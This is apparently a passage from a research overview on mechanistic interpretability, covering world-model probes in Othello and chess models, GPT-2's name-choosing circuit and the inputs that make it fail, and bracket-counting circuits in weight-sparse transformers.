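This test, unlike the edits, gave an unmodified network inputs that differed from its training data. But the researchers designed those inputs without using any knowledge of the network's internals, and they were testing the much broader claim that the model hadn't simply memorized games. The result is strong evidence against memorization. It is weaker evidence that the model can handle new positions, because different orders of moves can lead to the same board, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that some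 of the test boards may have come up in training. Even on a new board, the model may have seen the lines of discs around a particular square many times.

### Mine and yours

Li and colleagues found that a linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, got at least 20 percent of squares wrong, and they concluded that the model stores the board in a nonlinear form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the high error came from the choice of labels. Linear probes trained to read each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move, reached 99.6 percent accuracy, compared with at most about 75 percent when the labels were "black", "white" and "empty".

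A black disc is "mine" when black is about to move and "yours" one turn later. If the model has a direction in activation space for "mine", that direction stands for black on half of the turns and white on the other half, so a linear probe for black can't work on both. Some of the model's attention heads attend only to every second move, which separates one player's moves from the other's.

The new probes made the edit much simpler. Nanda and colleagues added one vector to the activations at each layer:

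x′ = x + α × (direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on the chosen square)

They tested it on 1,000 cases and also tried removing discs, which Li and colleagues hadn't done.

| Edit to Othello-GPT | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Gradient descent, unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Adding a vector to change a disc's color | 2.72 | 0.10 |
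| Adding a vector to remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The vector edit is better evidence than the gradient edit, even though the error counts are similar. Gradient descent can change the activations in any way that alters the probe's reading, perhaps including ways that have little to do with the board. Adding a vector leaves much less freedom, because the researchers specify which direction represents "mine" on a square, and the model's moves then show whether they were right. Baldwin (2024) recreated the linear probes in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* and also reported nearly perfect edits.

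*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probes with a stricter baseline than a network with random weights. Its baseline is how well one could guess a square's state from who played there and when, ignoring any discs flipped later. It also concludes that the case for an internal board is strongest with the "mine or yours" labels.

### Removing a chess piece

In Othello, the edits had worked well only on models trained on random games. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) suspected that the set of human Othello games had been too small. He trained two transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million chess games people had played online, about 120 times as many games as in the larger collection of Othello championship games. The models read each game's transcript one character at a time. Linear probes identified what was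 on a square with 99.1 percent accuracy in the smaller model and 99.6 percent in the larger one.

In each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen found a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted the direction that represented this piece on its square. He left the transcript unchanged, so the input still described a game with the piece on the board. He then sampled five moves from the model and checked whether they were legal with the piece gone.

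| Model | Board used to judge the moves | Legal moves before the edit | Legal moves after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | Piece removed | 41.0% | 90.4% |
| 16 layers | Piece removed | 40.5% | 92.0% |
| 8 layers | Original board | 99.8% | 81.8% |
| 16 layers | Original board | 99.9% | 85.4% |

The unedited models did badly on the changed board mainly because they tried to move the missing piece, so an edit could raise the score a lot just by discouraging moves of that piece. It did more than that, however. After the edit, 92.0 percent of the larger model's moves were legal with the piece gone, but only 85.4 percent were legal with it in place. At least 6.6 percent of the moves were therefore legal only because the piece was missing, such as moving a queen to the missing piece's square.

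Eight percent of the larger model's moves were still illegal on the edited board, a worse result than in Othello. The edit itself may cause some of these errors. When Karvonen deleted a pawn in one example, the model's representation of the other pawns also became less distinct. He could get legal moves about 98 percent of the time by trying many edit strengths for each move and looking for one that worked, but this is an upper limit because it uses the right answer to choose the edit. Success also depended on the layer edited. In the smaller model, editing a single layer worked 85.5 percent of the time for the best layer and 7.7 percent for the worst.

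### General rules or many local ones?

Researchers disagree about whether Othello-GPT keeps track of the board and applies the general rules of Othello to it, or combines many local rules, or heuristics, each about a few particular squares. Together, these heuristics would give the right board and the right moves nearly all the time. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and found that the models had learned very similar board features. They consider this much stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier work. Under either view, a probe could read the board and an edit could change the predicted moves, so the disagreement is about how the model calculates the board and the moves.

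The two accounts predict different mistakes. If the model applies general rules, its predictions should depend only on the board and whose turn it is. Two move orders that reach the same position should give the same predictions, and unusual positions shouldn't cause more errors than common ones. If the model relies on local rules, it should make mistakes where a rule is missing or where several rules conflict, so its predictions could differ between two move orders that reach the same position.

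Edits that produce unreachable boards can't settle this question. Each edit changes one square, and whether a move is legal depends only on the lines through the square being played. Those lines may each be common in ordinary games even if the board as a whole is impossible. Local rules would then also predict the legal moves correctly.

### Neurons that follow a rule

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, used a program to look for local rules. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict the neuron's activation from the board and the latest move, using at most four yes-or-no questions in a row. In the sixth of the model's eight layers, the trees explained more than 70 percent of the variation in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. A typical rule might be that a neuron becomes active when a certain square is empty, the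 next square on the diagonal is "yours" and the one after that is "mine".

The researchers then tested whether the model uses these neurons as the trees suggest. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two lines of discs that would each make a move there legal, such as a diagonal and a row. They then ablated the neurons that were supposed to recognize the diagonal. This should reduce the probability of the move when the diagonal makes it legal, but have little effect when the row does.

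Ablation lowered the move's probability by an average of 0.057 in the positions with the targeted line and 0.031 in the control positions. The difference was larger away from the center of the board. For the 48 squares outside the middle four by four, the probability fell below 1 percent of its original value in 7.7 percent of the targeted cases and 0.76 percent of the controls. This is a good control because the same neurons are ablated and the same move is legal in both sets of positions.

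These results support the local account but leave a lot unexplained. In most of the targeted cases, the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability, which Singh and colleagues take as a sign that other mechanisms contribute. They also cite work on circuits that pass changes of ownership from one turn to the next and don't follow such rules. And if the model had a neuron for every line that can make a move legal, it would make the same predictions as a program that applied the general rule, so only gaps or errors in the set of neurons would reveal the difference.

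Earlier researchers found a local rule that looks unreliable. A neuron in an early layer becomes active if the opponent has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and it pushes the model to mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule doesn't depend on whether the new disc trapped anything in that row. It would be wrong if, for example, A4 was legal because it trapped discs along a different line, and the discs on B4, C4 and D4 all belonged to the player about to move. A researcher could construct a game that leads to this position and predict that the model will get those squares wrong, unless other neurons correct the mistake.

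Nanda and colleagues found another sign that the model doesn't always work from a complete board. They compared the earliest layer at which their probe read all 64 squares correctly with the earliest layer at which the model's predicted moves were all correct. From about move 30 onward, the moves were often correct at an earlier layer than the board. Late in the game most empty squares are legal, so a simpler rule may be good enough. But the model still uses the board at that stage. Edits after move 30 reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

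### Two routes to the same board

A high rate of legal moves is weaker evidence that a model tracks the board than it seems. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 squares high, until the board is full. A model that picks columns at random has no information about the board, yet its move is legal in more than 99 percent of positions because the columns are rarely full.

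They proposed two tests that look further ahead. In the compression test, they take two openings that lead to the same board and have the model generate 30 continuations of one. The model passes if it gives every move in these continuations a probability above 1 percent after the other opening. In the distinction test, they take two different boards and check whether the model can tell which continuations are legal on one but not on the other. Recall is the share of true differences that the model detects, and precision is the share of detected differences that are real.

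Vafa and colleagues ran both tests on the Othello models that Li and colleagues had trained. They also let the models play whole games while replacing some of the models' moves with other legal ones, which they called detours.

| Test | Championship model | Random-games model |
|---|---|---|
| Compression precision | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Distinction precision | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.27 | 1.00 |
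| Games completed legally with no detours | 100% | 100% |
| The same, with 1% of moves replaced at random | 66% | 99% |
| The same, with 10% of moves replaced at random | 5% | 97% |

The championship model's score of zero on compression may partly have another explanation. A model trained on expert games gives a low probability to bad moves as well as illegal ones, and the order of the opening moves may be a clue to how good the players are. Its predictions could therefore differ after two openings that lead to the same board, even if it represented the board the same way both times. The detour test avoids this problem because it counts only illegal moves. It shows that the championship model follows the rules in games like those it was trained on but starts predicting illegal moves soon after an unusual move.

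The random-games model passed all the tests, as the general account predicts. But games with random detours closely resemble its training games, which consisted entirely of random legal moves. In a harder version of the test, Vafa and colleagues always replaced a move with the legal one that the model ranked lowest, and the model still completed at least 96 percent of its games. This success is evidence that the model learned the rules thoroughly for the positions that random play produces, but it doesn't show what the model would do far outside them.

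*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses these results to distinguish two senses of "world model". A model has a world model in the weak sense if its activations reveal the state of the world. In the strong sense, the representation must also be consistent, affect the model's behavior and work in new situations. The book counts the random-games model as an example of the strong sense and argues that a model recovers the structure of a world only as far as its training data require it to.

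### The mistakes that remain

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, divided the random-games model's illegal moves into three classes: placing a disc on an occupied square, placing one on an empty square without trapping anything, and making a move that would be legal only for the other player. They had the model generate 1,000 complete games by sampling moves from its own probabilities, and every move was legal in 885 of them.

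An illegal move in 11.5 percent of games amounts to roughly one in 500 moves. Li and colleagues reported a much lower rate, 0.01 percent, but they counted only the model's top prediction, while drawing moves at random sometimes selects an unlikely one. Cao and colleagues also used the model's probabilities to calculate the cumulative risk of at least one illegal move, leaving out positions in which a player has to pass. This risk reached 7.1 percent by move 58.

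The team then took real games and replaced one move with an illegal one, keeping the earlier moves the same. A linear probe on the activations classified moves as legal or illegal with 89 percent accuracy. A second probe, which also classified the type of violation, was least accurate on discs placed on occupied squares, although detecting these takes the least knowledge of the board. A cruder detector, which needed no labeled examples of illegal moves, measured how far the activations shifted from one move to the next. It ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and about 75 percent of the time when the team applied it to features from a sparse autoencoder.

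The model never saw these altered games in training, and each has a control that differs by a single move. But Cao and colleagues didn't test whether the model uses the information that the probes detected, leaving that for later work. Their results fit either account of what the model learned.

The model's errors after a pass give a better clue. *How High Is 0.6?* reports that the model's top prediction was legal in 99.94 percent of all the positions tested, but in only 98.67 percent of those after a pass. Illegal predictions were therefore about 20 times as common after a pass as they were overall. The list of moves doesn't mark a pass, so one player moves twice in a row. A program that tracked the board and applied the rules would still get the turn right, because it could work out that the other player had no legal move. A model that distinguishes the players by attending to every second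 move, as some of the attention heads seem to do, would sometimes get the turn wrong.

This explanation came after the result, so it still needs a test. If the model loses track of whose turn it is, its illegal moves after a pass should mostly be moves that would be legal for the other player. When Cao and colleagues sorted the model's mistakes, their third class consisted of exactly this kind of move, but they skipped positions with a pass.

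## Did knowing how GPT-2 picks a name reveal which sentences would make it fail?

People explained Othello-GPT's illegal moves after a pass only once they had seen them. Wang and colleagues instead traced how the language model GPT-2 small fills in a missing name, deduced what kind of sentence should confuse it, and only then tried such sentences. The model made far more mistakes on these than on ordinary sentences, but it still preferred the right name about three times in four. Later studies have examined why it did so well and how many of its other mistakes the explanation accounts for.

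### From a repeated name to an answer

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", John, the giver, is the subject, and Mary, the recipient, is the indirect object. Wang and colleagues filled 15 sentence templates with names from a list of 100 and with common places and objects. The giver's name always occurs twice and the recipient's once, so a procedure can find the recipient's name by listing the names, removing any that occur more than once, and outputting the one that remains.

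According to Wang and colleagues, the 26 heads in the circuit carry out this procedure as follows:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend back to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads get the same information by a longer route. Previous token heads have already copied "John" to the word after it, "went", and the induction heads find it there.
2. At the last word, "to", S-inhibition heads (the S stands for "subject") attend to the second "John" and collect this information. They pass it to the name mover heads, which then attend less to "John".
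3. Also at "to", the name mover heads attend mostly to "Mary" and raise the score of that name.

The researchers checked some of these roles on other material. When given a repeated sequence of random tokens, the duplicate token heads still attended to the earlier copy of each token. To test the name movers, they calculated what each head would output if it attended entirely to one name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

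The S-inhibition heads pass on both the position of the first "John" and the name itself. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in these heads' activations from sentences with different names or with the first two names swapped. The logit difference, which here is the recipient's score minus the giver's, came close to a simple sum:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × P + 0.99 × T

P is 1 if the position information points to the giver's first mention and −1 if it points to the recipient's. T is 1 if the name information matches the giver, −1 if it matches the recipient and 0 if it matches neither. When P and T are both 1, the formula gives 3.30, and the measured value was 3.55. When both are −1, it gives −3.30, and the measured value was −3.16, so the model strongly favored the wrong name. The heads therefore push the answer toward or away from a name by some amount, rather than simply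 ruling a name out, and wrong information can make them push in the wrong direction.

### Repeating the other name

The three-step procedure doesn't depend on who is giving the drink. The circuit gets the right answer because the repeated name is always the giver's in the sentences the researchers studied, so avoiding the repeated name also avoids the giver. If the recipient's name occurred twice as well, a rule of avoiding the giver would still leave the recipient's name, but the three-step procedure would strike out both names and have nothing left to output.

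Wang and colleagues built such passages by adding a short sentence in the middle. They might start with "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" and insert "Mary had a good day" after the first sentence. They also used sentences about her being tired or enjoying being with a friend. As a control, they inserted the same sentences with the giver's name instead.

| Inserted sentence | Mentions of John, the giver | Mentions of Mary, the recipient | Logit difference | Probability of the right name | Cases in which the wrong name scored higher |
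|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| About John (control) | 3 | 1 | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| About Mary | 2 | 2 | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

With the extra "Mary", the right name is only 3.4 times as likely as the wrong one, compared with about 35 times in ordinary sentences. Passages with an extra "John" are a good control because they differ from the "Mary" passages only in that name. The model did slightly better on them than on sentences with no insertion, so the extra sentence doesn't confuse the model by itself.

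The new passages differed from the sentences used to find the circuit, none of which had two repeated names. They were probably not off-distribution for GPT-2, whose training text must have included many such passages. The test therefore shows that the explanation extends to another kind of ordinary English, but not that it would hold for text unlike anything in the training data.

One of the two reservations Wang and colleagues raised was that someone could have found these sentences without the circuit, given enough effort. Someone who had seen only the model's answers might have guessed that it avoids whichever name appears more often. John is mentioned one more time than Mary in the ordinary sentences, two more times in the control and no more often in the confusing passages, so this guess ranks the three conditions in the right order. The researchers didn't compare their method with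 such guesses or with an automatic search.

They also cautioned that they didn't fully understand how the model processed the confusing passages. The S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". That makes sense if these heads respond to any repeated name, but the original analysis couldn't have shown that they do, because the recipient's name never occurred twice in its sentences.

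### Why the model still usually succeeds

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) studied similar sentences but emphasized that the model usually chooses the correct name even when both names occur twice. They argued that if the model really removes every repeated name, it should have no way to choose in that case. They wrote 200 ordinary sentences, 200 in which the recipient's name occurs twice, and 200 in which it occurs three times. They added the second mention with a phrase such as "Mary was happy" and the third with one such as "Mary sat on a bench".

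The logit difference was 3.48 on the ordinary sentences, 2.12 with two mentions of the recipient and 1.23 with three. The researchers estimated from the 2.12 figure that the model prefers the right name about 89 percent of the time when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues had measured a logit difference of 1.23 with only two mentions, so the size of the effect seems to depend heavily on the templates' wording.

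When Nainani and colleagues then ran the circuit alone, it did better than the whole model, even though they had designed the sentences to be impossible for the circuit.

| Mentions of the recipient | Whole model | Original circuit alone | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | not needed |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The numbers are logit differences. Faithfulness, calculated here as the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's, should be close to 1. It was 0.90 for the original circuit on ordinary sentences but 2.59 on sentences that mention the recipient three times.

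The researchers traced this to how they had isolated the circuit, which was by ablating every connection outside it. The recipient's name occurs only once in the original sentences, so the circuit has no connection that could carry information about its repetition. On the new sentences, the ablation therefore removes the information that interferes with the whole model's choice of name, and the S-inhibition heads receive information only about the giver. Nainani and colleagues named the effect "S2 Hacking", after the second mention of the subject.

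In the whole model, one S-inhibition head attends about equally to the second mention of each name, but in the isolated circuit it attends more than twice as much to the giver's. Two other S-inhibition heads attend mostly to the giver's second mention even in the whole model, which may help explain why the model still tends to answer correctly.

The researchers then repeated the search for a circuit on the new sentences. They found the same 26 heads in the same roles, and only had to add connections that carry information about the recipient's repeated name. The original circuit has 110 connections, and the extended versions have 120 and 130. These additions brought the circuit's logit difference back below the model's, to a little under 80 percent of it.

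Nainani and colleagues also found that the model does better on the sentences with two repeated names if the recipient's name comes first. They link this to a previous token head that attends mainly after whichever name appeared first. The three-step procedure doesn't include the order of the names.

### Right direction, wrong size

Both studies support the direction of the prediction. Repeating the recipient's name reduced the model's preference for the right answer, and a third mention reduced it further. The control in Wang and colleagues' study also shows that the effect depends on which name the extra sentence repeats.

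The same numbers refute a stronger prediction. If the model followed the procedure literally, it would strike out both names, so the logit difference would be near zero and the wrong name would win about half the time, but it won only 23.4 percent of the time. Nainani and colleagues also considered a version in which the model suppresses the most frequent name. Under that version, the model should prefer the giver when a sentence mentions the recipient three times and the giver twice, but on average it still favored the recipient.

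The researchers had identified the right heads and described most of their functions well, but the word "remove" was too strong. The formula for the S-inhibition heads already suggested this, since it describes pushes of a certain size that can partly cancel out. A procedure in which each repetition only lowers a name's score would fit the results better. But it would also fit almost any drop in the logit difference, so its predictions would be a weaker test unless someone calculated the size of the drop in advance.

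The published figures allow a rough forecast. In the sentences that Nainani and colleagues used, the second mention of the recipient lowered the logit difference by 1.37. If a third mention lowered it by the same amount, the difference would be 0.75, but the measured value was 1.23, so the effect of each repetition is not fixed. A better forecast would require calculating how the heads respond when several of them receive conflicting information, which is easier in models trained to have few weights.

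The prediction identified a kind of sentence on which the model fails more often, but not which sentences of that kind the model would get wrong. It also did not cover the mistakes the model makes on ordinary sentences, where only one name occurs twice.

### Ordinary sentences that the circuit gets wrong

Researchers usually judge a circuit by its average performance, but a good average can hide inputs on which the circuit and the model behave very differently. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tests three published circuits by searching for the inputs on which each differs most from the full model. The three are the name circuit, one that GPT-2 small uses to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a number above 32, and one that a four-layer transformer uses to name the next parameter in the description of a computer function.

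Their method has four steps:

1. Draw 1,000 sentences for the task and 1,000 replacement sentences with other names, numbers or parameters.
2. Pair every sentence with every replacement, which gives a million pairs.
3. For each pair, run the circuit on the first sentence while everything outside it takes its activations from the replacement.
4. Measure how far the circuit's output differs from the whole model's, and inspect the pairs with the largest difference.

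The measure in step 4 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = sum over all tokens of p × ln(p ÷ q)

Here p is the probability the model gives a token, and q is the probability the circuit gives it. The divergence is zero if the two agree on every token. Suppose only two tokens are possible and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the circuit gives both 0.5, the divergence is 0.37. If the circuit gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is 1.76.

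| Circuit | Average, any replacement | Worst case, any replacement | Average, similar replacement | Worst case, similar replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Function parameters | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Years | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

The name circuit did worst on an ordinary sentence, "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model answered "Tiffany", but the circuit's top answer was "them". The replacement sentence in this test could involve a different place and object, which made the test harsher than the conditions under which researchers had found the circuit. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend this choice by arguing that the published explanation doesn't depend on places or objects, so swapping them shouldn't matter. But KL divergence counts any change in the output, including in the probability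 of words other than the two names, and the explanation covers only the choice between the names.

Most of this objection doesn't apply to the columns for similar replacements, where the replacement sentence for the name task had the same place and object as the original. The average divergence fell from 5.15 to 0.59, so information about places and objects accounts for much of the divergence in the harsher test. Some large failures remained. For example, in a sentence where Jacob gives somebody a necklace after an enjoyable time with Stephen, the model correctly answered "Stephen" but the circuit answered "Jacob".

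The researchers noticed that many of the name circuit's worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace. They suggested that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts, but they didn't test this. The data set had only eight objects, and four of the ten worst cases involved a basketball, so romance is at best part of the explanation.

They explained the year circuit's largest differences, and they point out that somebody could have given the explanation in advance. These differences occurred when the real sentence had a late year, such as 1694, and the replacement had an early one, such as 1601. Only a few two-digit numbers are above 94, while nearly all are above 01, so the two sentences require very different outputs. Even in its ten worst cases, the year circuit gave the same top answer as the model.

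Random sampling can miss rare failures. The researchers calculated that about 1,300 independent samples are enough to estimate, with 95 percent confidence, the circuit's performance on all but the worst 5 percent of cases. This requires using the 96th percentile of the sample as a safety margin. But the estimate gives no upper limit on the failures in the remaining 5 percent, which are the ones an attacker would look for.

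In the ten worst cases for names with any replacement, the model always gave the right name, while the circuit's top answer was wrong in eight. In the ten worst cases with similar replacements, the circuit was wrong every time and the model was again always right. These sentences are therefore failures of the explanation, and they don't directly help find sentences that make the model fail. They show that the model's answers depend on something the published circuit leaves out.

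### The model's own mistakes

GPT-2 small also makes mistakes on unaltered sentences. The number depends on the sentences chosen and on what counts as a mistake. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an audit of the model's failures on the name task, reports that the model got 79.7 percent right. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, counted a mistake only if the giver's name scored higher than the recipient's. By that standard, the model made 884 mistakes in 100,000 sentences.

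They tested whether circuits reproduce those mistakes, using the circuit from Wang and colleagues and three others that programs had extracted automatically. For each circuit, they calculated how often it gave the same answer as the model, separately for the sentences the model got right and those it got wrong.

| Circuit | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong | Agreement when the model is right by a narrow margin |
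|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 99.5% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| ACDC (automatic) | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.1% |
| EAP-IG (automatic) | 99.1% | 41.7% | 81.9% |
| Edge Pruning (automatic) | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.0% |

These figures are for ablation with average activations, the method that Wang and colleagues used. Only two answers were possible, so whenever a circuit disagreed with one of the model's mistakes, it had chosen the right name. The manual circuit corrected about 85 percent of the model's mistakes. As in the experiment by Nainani and colleagues, the circuit was better at the task than the model it was supposed to explain.

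One possible reason is that the model chooses its wrong answers by narrow margins, so a slight inaccuracy in the circuit could change them. For the last column of the table, Zhang and colleagues matched the mistakes with right answers that the model had chosen by an equally narrow margin. The circuits still reproduced most of those right answers, so narrow margins explain only a small part of the gap.

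The result depends on the method and the task. When the researchers replaced activations with those from another sentence instead of an average, the manual circuit reproduced 40.6 percent of the mistakes, but its agreement on right answers fell to 91.2 percent. They also found that in larger models answering multiple-choice science questions, matching for narrow margins removed some of the gaps between right and wrong answers but not others.

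To find out what the manual circuit lacked, Zhang and colleagues used a program to search 3,574 combinations of a head and a position in the sentence. They added 63 that helped the circuit reproduce mistakes without losing many right answers. They then tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new sentences, 225 of which the model had got wrong. It reproduced 75.1 percent of the mistakes, up from 14.2 percent, while its agreement on right answers fell only from 99.3 to 98.9 percent.

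Two controls make this result more convincing. Adding the same number of similar parts, chosen at random, reproduced between 17 and 41 percent of the mistakes. Shifting the circuit's output toward the giver's name, by enough to lose the same number of right answers, reproduced 20 percent. The added heads therefore carry information about which sentences the model gets wrong, and don't just make the circuit worse at the task.

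Some of that information concerns the object. For example, the model wrongly completed "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to" with "Courtney". For the 137 mistakes that the larger circuit had newly reproduced, the researchers replaced what the added heads carried from the object's position with what they would carry if the object were "snack". The circuit switched to the right name in 107 cases. When the researchers also held the output of the S-inhibition heads fixed, 68 of those 107 corrections disappeared. So information about the object affects the answer largely through the S-inhibition heads, which are supposed to respond to the repeated name.

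This goes beyond the three-step procedure, which doesn't use the object, and it fits the finding that the original circuit does worse with some objects than with others. But the experiment edited activations while the circuit still received the original sentence. A test of a constructed input would put "snack" in the sentence itself and predict that the unmodified model now gives the right name. Controls could change another word, such as the place. Zhang and colleagues also don't know which properties of the objects matter, so their account doesn't yet show how to pick new objects that would cause mistakes.

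### Mistakes found first and explained afterward

García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, also looked for inputs on which GPT-2 small fails, but used the circuit differently. In their task, the model had to complete acronyms, such as by outputting "O" after "The Chief Executive Officer (CE".

To locate the heads involved, they first patched in activations from acronyms with a different third word, and found that three heads mattered most. Further experiments suggested that these heads attend to the third word and copy its initial. Two of them also belong to the name circuit, one as a name mover and the other as a backup name mover.

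The researchers then had a program search for words that make the model choose the wrong letter:

1. Start with an acronym the model completes correctly, and turn its third word into a vector of numbers.
2. Calculate which change to the vector would do most to make the whole model's answer wrong, and move the vector a little in that direction.
3. Find the real noun whose vector is closest to the new one.
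4. Repeat from step 2, and keep the acronym if the model gets it wrong.

The researchers collected 1,000 such acronyms and compared their third letters with those in the original data. A was about six times as common among the failures as in the original set, and S about three times. To trace the cause, they calculated how much each head's output raised or lowered the score of the right letter. For both letters, the backup name mover lowered that score the most, and it consistently raised the score of Q.

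The researchers had located the circuit before the search, but they didn't use it to choose the words. The search adjusted each word according to the output of the whole model, which required no knowledge of the heads involved. They explained the failures only after finding them, so this is a diagnosis rather than a prediction. The model has 144 attention heads, so finding one that contributed to a mistake is weak evidence that anyone could have foreseen the mistake. By contrast, Wang and colleagues made a prediction that could have been wrong, because the model might have handled the repeated names correctly.

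A diagnosis can still be useful because it suggests which part of the model to repair and can supply a prediction for a later test. If the backup name mover head tends to confuse A with Q, researchers could calculate its output for nouns beginning with A that the search never tried, rank the nouns by how strongly the head favors Q, and predict that the model will fail most often on the highest-ranked ones. Nouns beginning with A for which the head doesn't favor Q would be the control.

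## How exactly can a fully traced small circuit predict its own failures?

Knowing the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to pick a name let researchers predict which kind of sentence would be difficult, but not how often the model would fail on one. Researchers can be more exact when a mechanism is simple enough to follow from input to output. They have traced such mechanisms in a transformer that closes brackets in computer code, another that adds numbers, and a network that classifies handwritten digits. In each case, the explanation implies a particular mistake, and researchers can calculate which inputs should cause it.

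### Training a model to have few connections

Most of the weights in an ordinary transformer are nonzero, so each neuron takes in a little information from a great many places. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero. They call these models weight-sparse, and ordinary models dense. The training works as follows:

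1. Give a transformer similar to GPT-2 a batch of Python code, and adjust its weights so that it predicts the next token better.
2. In each weight matrix, set all but the largest weights to zero.
3. Repeat, keeping fewer and fewer weights until about halfway through training, and then hold the number fixed.

The sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few channels, the individual numbers in the vector that the model keeps for each token. This makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

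The OpenAI team then wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing some code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of the model's parts that could still do the task well while every other part stayed fixed at its average activation. These sets, called circuits, had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in a dense model that predicted code equally well. When the researchers instead ablated the circuit and left the rest of the model intact, performance on the task collapsed.

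Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, so the team doesn't expect the method to produce a leading model. Working out a circuit by hand took a researcher about a day. The team did this for three tasks, chosen because their circuits looked simple, so the bracket circuit shows what is possible in an easy case.

### Averaging the brackets

Python programmers write a list between square brackets, and they can put lists inside other lists. At the end of a flat list the model should output one closing bracket, and at the end of a nested list it should output two. According to Gao and colleagues, the model chooses in three steps:

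1. Detect. Each opening bracket activates three channels, which an attention head in the second layer combines into a single bracket detector.
2. Average. The head gives about equal weight to every token so far, so its output is the average of the detector over the whole context. It writes this average to a channel that the researchers call "list depth".
3. Compare. A head in the fourth layer compares the list depth with a threshold. Above the threshold, it raises the score for two closing brackets.

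Attention weights add up to one, so a head can average easily but has difficulty counting. An average works well enough when lists are of ordinary length and no stray brackets come before them.

A simplified formula shows where it should go wrong:

signal = k ÷ n

Here k is the number of opening brackets and n is the number of tokens in the context. Suppose the model outputs two closing brackets when the signal is above 0.15. The threshold and the lengths below are invented, and the model's real activations are on a different scale.

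| Input | Opening brackets | Tokens | Signal | Closing brackets by the formula | Correct number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | 2 | 2 |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | 1 | 2 |
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| Flat list after a comment with an unmatched bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | 2 | 1 |
| Flat list after a comment with no bracket | 1 | 12 | 0.08 | 1 | 1 |

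The formula gives too few closing brackets for a nested list that grows too long, and too many for a flat list that follows a comment containing an unmatched opening bracket. The last row is the control for the comment, since it adds the same number of tokens without the bracket.

The real threshold is gradual. The head in the fourth layer has an attention sink, a fixed score that competes with the tokens for the head's attention. When the list depth is low, nearly all the attention goes to the sink and the head outputs almost nothing. With invented strengths, the share of attention that goes to the tokens might be:

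share = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(6 − 40 × signal))

This gives 12 percent at a signal of 0.10, 50 percent at 0.15 and 88 percent at 0.20. As a nested list grows, the model should therefore gradually become less confident in two brackets, with no sudden switch at the fourteenth token, where the signal first drops below 0.15.

### Two attacks on the model

Gao and colleagues tried both kinds of input. When they put a code comment with unmatched opening brackets before a flat list, the model closed the list with two brackets. When they made a nested list very long, the model closed it with one. The second error occurred in both the complete model and the isolated circuit. It followed the activation of the list-depth channel, which shrank in proportion to the number of tokens.

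These predictions are more specific than the one about GPT-2's names. A researcher who knew only that the model was bad at brackets couldn't have predicted that one change would add a bracket and the other would remove one. The match with the list-depth channel also makes it less likely that the long list failed for some unrelated reason. The team predicted which way each answer would change, but the paper doesn't give the length at which it should change. Predicting that length would require calculating the threshold from the weights before running the model.

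These inputs differed from the examples used to find the circuit, but the training data probably contained similar ones, since long lists and stray brackets both occur in real Python code.

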